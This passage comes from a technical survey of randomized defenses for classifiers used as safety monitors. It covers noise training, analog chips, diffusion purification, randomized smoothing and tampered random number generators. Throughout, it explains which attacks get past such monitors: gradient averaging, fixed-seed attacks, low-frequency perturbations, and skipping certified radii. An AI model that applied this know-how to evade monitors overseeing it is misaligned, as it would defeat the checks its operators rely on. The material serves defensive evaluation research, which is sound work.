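The attack didn't average over random draws, which complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues observed that fine-tuning on noisy data also makes gradients smoother, so the same attack may have become more effective partly because its gradients improved. They did average over 20 draws per step in a smaller test with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, where the attacker tried to produce one particular wrong label.

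| Noise (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the network with the most noise has an accuracy of 10.1 percent, about what guessing would give with ten classes. It looks unbreakable because its answers have so little to do with the image that small changes to the image can't steer them.

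The last column fits the theory less well. The attack's success rate falls from 63.1 to 12.3 percent as the noise grows, but it should stay about the same if fine-tuning and voting simply restored the undefended network. These figures overstate the defense's strength, because the attacker had to produce one chosen label and because clean accuracy also falls. Still, a network that classifies 71 percent of clean images correctly and resists four in five attacks retains some protection.

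The one-dimensional example cannot show this effect, because its best classifier for noisy inputs, once voting is added, is the original classifier. A network trained on heavy noise learns a different function, which changes more slowly as the input changes. Randomized smoothing bases its certificates on the same slow change. A vote over 500 draws gives nearly the same answer every time, so unpredictable verdicts are unlikely to explain the remaining resistance.

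### Noise during training only

If the benefit lies in the learned function, noise during training should help even when the finished classifier is deterministic. Omidi and colleagues tested this in 2026 by running a graphics processor at too low a voltage, which slows the transistors and makes some calculations slightly wrong. To observe the errors, they multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the part of each number that holds its fine detail. The errors were so small that an already trained network was about as accurate at low voltage as at normal voltage.

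They then trained three small image networks entirely at the lowest stable voltage, with the same starting weights and seeds as a second set trained at normal voltage. They tested both sets at normal voltage, so the attacker faced no random draws and could compute exact gradients. Under 100 steps of PGD, the low-voltage networks kept more accuracy at every limit on image changes where either version had any left. The same was true when the training data included attack images, which is already one of the best defenses known. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks.

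There were no random draws at test time, so they cannot have produced this gain. Omidi and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest that the errors lead training toward a flatter function. Their only attack was PGD, which follows gradients, and a flat function can have gradients too small to follow. An attack that uses no gradients would be a useful check.

*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2024) gives similar evidence from networks that store their weights in memristors, electrical components that sometimes get stuck at one value. Training with simulated faults made very small networks less vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack, even when the simulated faults differed from the real ones. Since the faults didn't have to match, the benefit probably comes from the network learning a generally smoother function, though a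 one-step attack is a weak test.

### Noise in analog chips

Analog in-memory chips store a network's weights as electrical conductances and do the multiplication inside the memory, which saves energy but adds random error whenever they run. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, attacked an image classifier on such a chip at IBM. The classifier was harder to fool than the same network on digital hardware, both with PGD, which uses gradients, and with two attacks that don't, so spoiled gradients can't explain the whole difference. It was also less accurate on the chip, scoring 84.3 percent on CIFAR-10 against 88.4 percent for the original network in software.

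Writing weights to the chip leaves fixed errors, and reading the weights adds new noise on every run. In simulations, Lammie and colleagues set each kind of noise to lower accuracy by the same 5 percent, and each reduced the attack's success by about the same amount. Redrawing the noise on every run therefore gave no measurable extra protection. Fixed errors can still protect the chip if they are secret. An attacker who doesn't know a chip's exact weights has to guess them, and Lammie and colleagues note that attack images made for one chip are specific to that chip.

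An attacker was also given access to the chip itself, and ran 2,000 test multiplications on each block of memory to estimate the real weights, then computed gradients from the estimates. This worked better than attacks built on a simulated chip, but less well than the same method on digital hardware. Each step used a single noisy run, so averaging over several runs might close part of the gap. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes an earlier simulation in which analog hardware gave substantial protection against attackers who didn't know about it, but much less against those who had access to it.

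Chip designers regard this noise as a defect. Noise-aware training exposes a network to simulated chip noise so that it learns to cope. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) improved image classification by up to 5.3 percent over the standard form of this training. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply noise-aware training to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Lammie and colleagues expect the chips' natural robustness to decline as such methods improve, the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe.

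Some of the protection may remain without the noise. When Lammie and colleagues retrained their network with simulated chip noise and ran it in ordinary deterministic software, it was harder to attack than the original, and its accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points lower. An operator could get this part of the protection without buying a noisy chip.

Hardware noise could even harm monitors built on language models. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that noise in a language model's weights or internal signals can weaken its safety training. That work concerns models that are supposed to behave safely themselves, so it is an open question whether noise would also harm a model that judges other models' behavior.

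### Where random draws may still help

Certificates aside, one case where Gao and colleagues think randomness at test time could be worth having is against an attacker who can make only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations. Noisy answers then make it hard to find an input that passes reliably. The advantage may not last unless the defender keeps changing the transformations, because an attacker can sometimes work them out from the answers and do the averaging on a private copy. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report finding no evidence that random pre-processing works against a white-box attacker.

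The other situation is a task that splits into independent parts, each sufficient for a good answer. For example, a keyword detector might recognize a spoken word from any of several frequency bands. If the defender picks a band at random, an attacker who has altered only one band will usually miss, and one who alters all of them has to spread a limited perturbation more thinly. The classifier can gain this protection while being accurate on every band, as long as a change that fools it on one band has little effect on the others. Padding and noise don't meet that condition, because a retrained network processes every padded or noisy copy in nearly the same way.

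## Diffusion purification and the fixed-seed test

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image to mask an attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and then classifies the result. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, is trained to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. Gao and colleagues are skeptical of this defense because they think a noisy classifier's errors protect it, and denoising repairs those errors. But when the defense first appeared, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71 percent. Better attacks have since reduced that to about 42 percent, and an attacker who knows the random draws can reduce the robust accuracy of a closely related defense to about 17 percent. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the drop when the attacker knows the draws.

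### Adding and removing noise

The best-known version is DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts by computing

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the image, ε is random noise from a normal distribution, and a is about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much erases what the picture shows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, each time estimating what remains and subtracting part of it. A standard type of diffusion model called DDPM also adds a little fresh noise at each step. With 100 steps and 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, one verdict depends on about 300,000 random numbers. A variant called DDIM adds no noise on the way back, so only its starting noise is random.

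Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean originals, although Nie and colleagues had observed that purified images match the originals. An attacked image started at a Euclidean pixel distance of 1.08 from the original. Adding noise increased the distance to 8.98, and denoising reduced it only to 3.65. That is more than three times the starting distance, so the defense doesn't work by undoing the attack.

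### Better gradients, lower accuracy

To compute a gradient, an attacker must work backward through the classifier and every denoising step, which normally requires keeping all the intermediate results in memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving an equation numerically. Their attack left DiffPure with 70.64 percent robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit.

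Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the adjoint method gave poor gradients. When PGD used these gradients, averaged over 20 draws per step (EOT), accuracy was 74.38 percent. When they instead took ordinary gradients through a shortened denoising process, accuracy fell to 46.84 percent.

Gradients through a shortened process are still approximate. An attacker can get exact gradients by saving the image after each denoising step and recomputing everything else as needed, which takes more time but little memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) both use this method against DiffPure.

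| Test of DiffPure | Gradients | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Approximate | 4,000 | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues, short attack | Exact | 200 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, long attack | Exact | 4,000 | 48.93% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 2,000 | 41.76% |

Each test used about 500 to 1,000 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Exact gradients don't clearly beat Lee and Kim's shortcut, but every attack with reasonable gradients and enough steps leaves fewer than half the images correctly classified.

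Some of the variation comes from how researchers score a random defense. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reported robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points lower than under earlier attacks. Du and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 46.88 percent from that paper for the DiffPure type of purifier. When they ran the same attack and scored its images on the average of 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.57 percent. They warn that stopping at the first draw that gives a wrong answer overstates the attack's strength.

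Averaging over 50 purifications in the defense itself makes it more likely to return whichever verdict most draws give, as majority voting did in the one-dimensional example. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, averaging raised clean accuracy from 89.00 to 93.33 percent but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69 to 42.75 percent.

They also attacked an older purifier built on an energy-based model, which moves the image toward more natural-looking pictures in 1,500 small random steps. Its robust accuracy fell from 54.90 percent under an earlier attack with approximate gradients to 6.08 percent under one with exact gradients and 20 draws per step. The attacker did not know the draws used for scoring, so even a very long random process can have inputs that fool it under most draws.

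These attacks take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to attack 1,024 larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, or about 1.3 processor-hours per image. That would be too slow for an attack in real time, but not for one prepared in advance.

### When the attacker knows the draws

In a fixed-seed test, the attacker computes gradients with the same noise that the defense will use when it classifies the image. The purifier is then deterministic, so the attacker doesn't need to average gradients over random draws. Liu and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, as did Liu and Wei, with a DDPM purifier that is similar to DiffPure but uses a smaller network.

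| Test of a DDPM purifier | Unknown draws, one per step | Unknown draws, EOT | Known draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 60.25% | 47.27% | 16.80% |
| Liu and Wei | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |

The fair comparison for the 16.80 percent is the 47.27 percent for the same purifier, rather than DiffPure's 70.64 percent, which is sometimes used. Liu and Wei found a similar drop on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255, from 59.0 percent with EOT to 29.5 percent with the seed fixed. Purification still gives some protection when the seed is fixed, since the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Liu and colleagues' tests scored 0 percent under attack.

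Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker only part of the noise. Knowing the starting noise reduced accuracy from 47.27 to 45.41 percent, and knowing the noise of the denoising steps reduced it to 35.25 percent. Knowing both reduced it to 16.80 percent. The DDIM purifier, whose only randomness is the starting noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

Lucas and colleagues had reported a very different result in 2023, when a purifier with one fixed seed kept 67 of its 88 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Their attack was weaker, which is the most likely reason for the difference. Fixing the seed removes the noise from the gradients but does not correct any other error in them. In Lee and Kim's test, replacing the adjoint method lowered DiffPure's accuracy by more than 27 points with no change to the randomness. A fixed-seed figure is therefore an upper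 estimate too, and the purifier probably kept those 67 points more because the attack was weak than because purification hardly needs randomness.

### Masking and secrecy

Liu and Wei split robust accuracy into two parts:

robust accuracy = accuracy with the seed fixed + remainder due to randomness

For their EOT attack, this splits the 59.3 points into 23.7 that they call genuine robustness and 35.6 that they call gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients. Liu and colleagues have similar results but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They call randomness the primary driver of the defense's robustness and say that the defense can be weak at purifying attacked images.

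Much of this dispute is about which attacker matters. The earlier monitor with ten draws and no shared blind spots would show no robustness in a fixed-seed test. Keeping the draw secret would still stop nine attempts in ten, so it would be wrong to call that protection masking.

The fixed-seed figure applies when the attacker knows the seed. If the operator draws a fresh, secret seed for every input, the attacker needs one input that works for as many seeds as possible. The fixed-seed test doesn't show whether such an input exists. The EOT figure is only an upper estimate of the protection, because a better attack may find an input that works for most seeds.

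The 35.6 points therefore combine the real benefit of a secret draw with whatever the attack failed to find, and only the second part is masking. Results from Du and colleagues suggest that this second part is large. They attacked a DDPM purifier with the same classifier design as Liu and Wei's and almost the same clean accuracy (85.7 percent compared with 86.0). They used 2,000 gradients per image, where Liu and Wei had used 600, and reduced the purifier's accuracy on single random draws to 40.2 percent. If the two purifiers are comparable, about 19 of the 35.6 points came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

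Keeping the seed secret therefore accounts for at most 16 or 17 percentage points, assuming 23.7 percent is the right figure for a known seed. Liu and Wei used only 40 steps, so a longer attack might lower that figure too.

### Attacks built for different seeds

Some evidence suggests that keeping the random draw secret protects against attacks. Liu and Wei built attack images for one seed and tested them under another. Accuracy was 77.4 percent, compared with 23.7 percent when the seeds matched. Perturbations built for two different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. An EOT perturbation had an average correlation of 0.17 with the one built for the seed in use.

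Liu and Wei take the 0.17 as a sign that EOT falls far short of the best attack. But their best attack knows the seed, and an attacker without that knowledge can't follow every seed's best direction at once. Simple geometry gives a rough idea of what averaging could achieve. Suppose the best directions for any two seeds have correlation ρ. The average of m such directions then has a correlation with the best direction for a new seed of

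ρ ÷ √[ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m ]

With ρ = 0.082 and the 15 draws that Liu and Wei used, this is about 0.22, a little above the 0.17 they measured. With unlimited draws it rises to √ρ, or about 0.29, so more averaging should help the attacker, but only up to that limit.

Whether 0.29 is enough depends on how close the image is to the classifier's decision boundary. Liu and Wei propose that, near a given image, the classifier starts to make mistakes once a perturbation moves far enough in one particular direction, while movement in other directions hardly matters. They tested this on 1,000 images by gradually turning random perturbations toward the attack direction, and accuracy usually dropped sharply at some point. Under this model, an attacker with a correlation of 0.29 moves the image 29 percent as far in that direction as someone who knows the seed would, which is enough only for images near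 the boundary.

This ceiling doesn't prove protection, because an image may have several dangerous directions, and an attacker might find one that works for many seeds even if it isn't the best for any of them. Liu and Wei couldn't measure how quickly the protection disappears as the correlation rises, because none of their attacks without the seed had a correlation above 0.2.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the attacker 128 complete sets of noise and averaged the gradients over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one built for a single known set. They conclude that no direction works against all the noise, so randomness gives real protection even when the attacker knows every possible draw. The test is useful because the attacker only has to guess which of the 128 sets the defense will use. But they took a single gradient step on 128 images and measured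 the loss instead of counting wrong verdicts. A longer attack on the same 128 sets would give much stronger evidence either way.

### Compression of the image space

Liu and Wei found a different explanation for the protection that remains when the seed is fixed. They ran a group of slightly different copies of one image through the purifier. The copies' average distance from the center of the group grew from 1.00 to 3.28 with fresh noise each time, but shrank to 0.24 with the same noise each time. Liu and Wei call this shrinking compression, and measure it as the distance between two images after purification divided by the distance before.

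For the DDPM purifier this ratio is 0.231, so a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier as a change of roughly 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how large a change the plain classifier could withstand on each image, and used this to predict the purifier's robust accuracy without attacking it.

| Purifier with a fixed seed | Compression ratio | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
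|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the starting noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are fairly close, but they come from random perturbations, which the purifier may shrink more than it shrinks an attacker's. The denoising steps cause the compression by pulling an image toward the kind of natural picture the diffusion model has learned. Adding the starting noise mostly shifts all the copies by about the same amount.

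The middle row is the most useful one for an operator. Removing the starting noise reduces the randomness, yet with a known seed it raised robust accuracy from 23.7 to 34.9 percent and slightly raised clean accuracy. Du and colleagues' attack left a DDPM purifier with secret draws at about 35 to 40 percent robust accuracy. A purifier with a public seed may therefore come close to one with a secret seed, though the public-seed version has been tested only against a 40-step attack. Both figures are far below the 75.28 percent that the best deterministic classifier on *RobustBench* reaches at the same limit.

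Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of strengthening DiffPure, adding randomness and improving the purification. Adding more noise to the denoising steps raised robust accuracy from 55.96 to 59.77 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26 to 85.25 percent. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on images with adversarial perturbations raised robust accuracy to 62.11 percent and clean accuracy to 89.94 percent. Similar fine-tuning also helped against an attacker who knew the random draws.

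### Low-frequency attacks

All the attacks so far limit how much each pixel can change. In 2025, Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu introduced DiffBreak, whose strongest attack makes smooth, broad changes and instead limits how different the image looks. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran this attack against a version of DiffPure, averaging over 20 draws, and robust accuracy fell to 0.0 percent.

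That figure isn't comparable with the 42 percent above, because the attacker is allowed to change individual pixels by more. It does match Liu and Wei's finding that compression is strong for changes that make a picture look unnatural and weak for changes that resemble natural variation. Smooth changes probably resemble natural variation, so the denoising leaves them largely in place whatever the random draw. A monitor's attackers rarely face a pixel limit, so this result may be more relevant to an operator than the higher figures.

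Wesego and Rooshenas propose a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image toward a combination of lightly and heavily denoised versions. One variant, which also uses a learned model of attackers' perturbations, kept 90.10 percent accuracy on 64 images under the low-frequency attack. The basic version scored 88.27 percent under PGD with EOT at the usual 8/255 limit, but that attack used approximate gradients. Its accuracy was 71.09 percent on 128 images under AutoAttack with gradients through the full process. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack about 17 points weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, so a full-gradient PGD attack could well reduce the new purifier's accuracy further.

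## Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Better attacks have repeatedly lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion purification, and the next one may lower it again. Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty because it comes with a certificate, a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the verdict. Like purification, it adds random noise to the input, but the proof is about an average over all possible noise, and the random draws are used only to estimate that average.

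### The smoothed classifier

Take any classifier f, the "base classifier". The smoothed classifier g gives an input x whichever label f gives most often when x has random noise added to it:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[ f(x + ε) = c ], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Randomized smoothing adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Researchers usually set σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise moves a 224 by 224 color photograph a Euclidean distance of about 194, while the attacks that smoothing guards against move it by about 1.

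According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first guarantees for randomized smoothing came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy statistic reveals about any one person. These guarantees were correct but smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest guarantee that the label probabilities alone can justify.

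### Where the radius comes from

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function. A monitor has only two verdicts, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier flags 99 percent of the noisy copies of a harmful image. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 1.16. For a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

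With two labels, the proof goes as follows:

1. The attacker moves x by some perturbation δ, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap.
2. The defender knows only that f flags a share p_A of the old cloud, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of the points that f lets through.
3. The worst arrangement puts them all as far as possible in the direction of δ, where the moving cloud gains the most. In that case f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, flags everything on the near side and passes everything beyond.
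4. That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, f flags a share Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ) of the new cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation.
5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius.

For any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same label probabilities would change its prediction, so a larger guarantee requires knowing more about f. Real networks usually do better than the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked images they had certified, they succeeded on 17 percent at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53 percent at twice that radius.

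The formula in the fourth step also covers a monitor that looks at a single noisy copy and takes no vote. For the image above, the worst cases are:

| Size of the attacker's change | Share of single noisy copies flagged | Verdict of the exact vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | Flagged |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | Flagged |
| 1.0 | 62.8% | Flagged |
| 1.5 | 25.0% | Passed |

If the attacker's limit is 0.5, the single-copy monitor's worst-case pass probability for this image is therefore at most 9.2 percent. This is an upper bound, unlike the result of an attack. The vote does better than the single-copy monitor inside the radius, because nothing passes there, but it can do worse outside it.

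Pinot and colleagues prove a bound for single noisy copies that requires no knowledge of the input. Noise can limit the error added by a perturbation of size d to 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, which is 38 percentage points when d and σ are both 0.5. The bound is weaker because it has to cover inputs on which the noisy copies disagree much more. On CIFAR-10, their networks had clean accuracy above 82 percent and a guaranteed accuracy of 45 percent at a distance of 0.5.

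### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

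The certificate for any one input therefore has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. In the example, if 99 percent of the copies get the label, the radius of 1.16 shrinks by about 0.02 with 100,000 copies and by about 0.17 with 1,000.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the true p_A could be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound on it is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies that is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

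| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 copies of it. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) notes.

But an operator doesn't have to certify live traffic. A faster procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input in 0.15 seconds, returns the majority label if its lead is clear, and otherwise abstains. It abstained on 12 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the monitor flags every input on which it abstains, the attacker gains nothing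 by forcing an abstention, but some innocent inputs are flagged too.

### A fixed function behind the random draws

The probability p_A is a fixed number for each input. Estimates of it vary slightly from one set of random draws to another, just as two polls taken on the same day give slightly different estimates of a party's support. The smoothed classifier g depends only on such probabilities, so it is deterministic, and the theorem is about g. If someone could calculate p_A exactly, the monitor would need no random draws and would keep its certificate.

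This is clearest for linear classifiers, where the exact answer is known. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives back the same classifier, and that the certified radius equals the input's distance to the boundary. The noise therefore adds no protection, as in the one-dimensional majority-vote example.

Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that a tester can also draw one set of noise and reuse it for every image in a test set. Each certificate is still valid. The only difference is that an unlucky set may spoil several at once.

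Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and fresh noise under attack in 2023. With about five or more noisy copies, both had the same robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues had used at least 100 copies, so the usual settings are far above five. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to "self-ensembling", which means combining many answers from around the original input.

Reusing a seed weakens the guarantee in one respect, because the 99.9 percent confidence applies only to inputs chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who knows all 100 noise patterns could look for an input on which they give a misleading vote, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The comparison suggests that this knowledge helps PGD little, but it might help a longer attack more. Using more copies should make the vote harder to skew.

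Some deterministic networks have the same kind of certificate without any noise. Smoothing works because averaging over the noise forces the label probabilities to change slowly as the input moves, and a designer can build slow change into the network directly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so a single run gives a certified radius from the gap between the network's top scores. Networks of this kind long performed poorly on ImageNet, where smoothing had little competition. *LipNeXt* scales them to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percent over earlier networks of the type.

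### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It excludes wrong labels because a certificate only shows that a label is stable, and a wrong label can be very stable.

The theorem has stayed the same since 2019, and most of the progress has come from base classifiers that read noisy images better. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise from each copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs in one step. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, added a second smoothed network that chooses the noise level for each image. These are the certified accuracies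 on ImageNet:

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

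The first two rows use the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row. The best figures are about 64 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 52 percent at 1.0, and differences of about a point between methods mean little. On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues reached 61.4 percent at 0.5 and 39.2 percent at 1.0, up from 43 and 22 percent in 2019.

In the two denoiser rows, more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. With σ at 0.5, accuracy is much higher at small radii but drops to zero at 2.0, because 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 1.6 at that noise level. Choosing the noise per image reduces the trade-off but takes about 60 percent more computation. Noise also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The classifier behind the denoiser labels 88.6 percent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly on its own, and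 74.4 percent after smoothing with σ at 0.5.

Unlike the defenses that Gao and colleagues studied, smoothing benefits from a base classifier that is more accurate under noise, because errors under noise lower p_A and shrink the certified radius.

Certification has also become faster. Lei and colleagues' method takes 6 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 copies, while one earlier diffusion-based method took 52 minutes. Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling, but their guarantees deserve more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of the noise from one run of the network and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The calculation treats most of the network as linear around the input, an approximation meant for small noise, so the radius is only as reliable as that approximation.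 *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the label probabilities and calibrates its predictions on sample data. This kind of calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the sample, but an attacker's inputs may not.

### Changes outside the guarantee

The certificate covers changes up to a given Euclidean distance, and many attackers face a different limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest change within the usual 8/255 limit has a Euclidean length of

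(8/255) · √3072 = 1.74

The CIFAR-10 classifier of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 8.8 percent at a radius of 1.75. That is far below the 75.28 percent of the best deterministic classifier on *RobustBench*, but better attacks could lower the *RobustBench* figure and cannot lower the certified one.

The conversion gets worse as images get larger. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same 8/255 change has a length of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2 to certify that distance. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images remain readable under heavier noise, which offsets some of the loss. But the accuracy of the denoiser classifier in the table has already fallen to 56 percent when σ is 1.

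The method suits monitors whose inputs are measurements. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects intrusions in network traffic, using a vote over 20 noisy copies of each input. In every test, the share of inputs that withstood attack was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. This is weak evidence of robustness beyond the certificate, because the attacks were built against a different model and the share that withstood attack counts only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

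Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. A harmful request can keep its meaning while every word changes, and a certificate for small numerical changes doesn't cover such a rewording. Smoothing for prompts uses random edits instead of Gaussian noise, but its guarantee holds only up to a limited number of edits, so it doesn't cover a complete rewording either.

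Publishing a certified radius can even help an attacker. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, cite an attack by Cullen and colleagues that skips every perturbation inside the radius, where searching would be wasted. This attack succeeded more often than earlier attacks on smoothed classifiers.

### Faulty random numbers

Computers usually produce noise with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates a random-looking sequence from a seed. If the noise doesn't follow the normal distribution, the estimate of p_A is wrong, and so is the radius. Dahiya and colleagues altered the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Their most effective attack changed at most one bit in every 64. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a σ of 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each.

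In the strongest version, all the noise was positive. This overstated the radius by at least half for 28 percent of the images on which the normal and altered versions agreed, and in one case by a factor of 81. The radius in this setup can't exceed 0.80, so the true radius for that image was at most about 0.01, which is almost no protection. A subtler version overstated the radius by at least half for 9 percent of the images.

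The standard tests for random number generators, from the US standards agency NIST, can miss such changes. Three of the tests caught every altered generator when run on a million bits at a time. But for the two versions hardest to detect, the pass rate fell sharply only above 100,000 bits, and NIST's minimum for these tests is 100 bits. Testing whether the finished noise was normally distributed caught most of the remaining cases, but one weak alteration passed that test too.

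The attacker needs access to the operator's software, which is a strong assumption, though Dahiya and colleagues note that the US National Security Agency once got a weakened generator into a cryptographic standard. The attack also shows that smoothing depends little on secrecy. The noise for a certificate mainly has to have the right distribution, rather than be unpredictable like a cryptographic key. A tester can publish the seed after certifying a test set without invalidating the certificates.

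Rounding can make a certificate false even when no attacker has tampered with the random number generator. Because computers round sums, adding noise to a pixel leaves traces of the original value in the last digits. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects these traces. It takes a single noisy pixel x and checks whether (x − a) + a equals x in the computer's arithmetic, with a set to 210/255. The check always succeeded when the noise had been added to a, but only 46 percent of the time when it had been added to 0. With σ at 0.5, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.9 around a, even though the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

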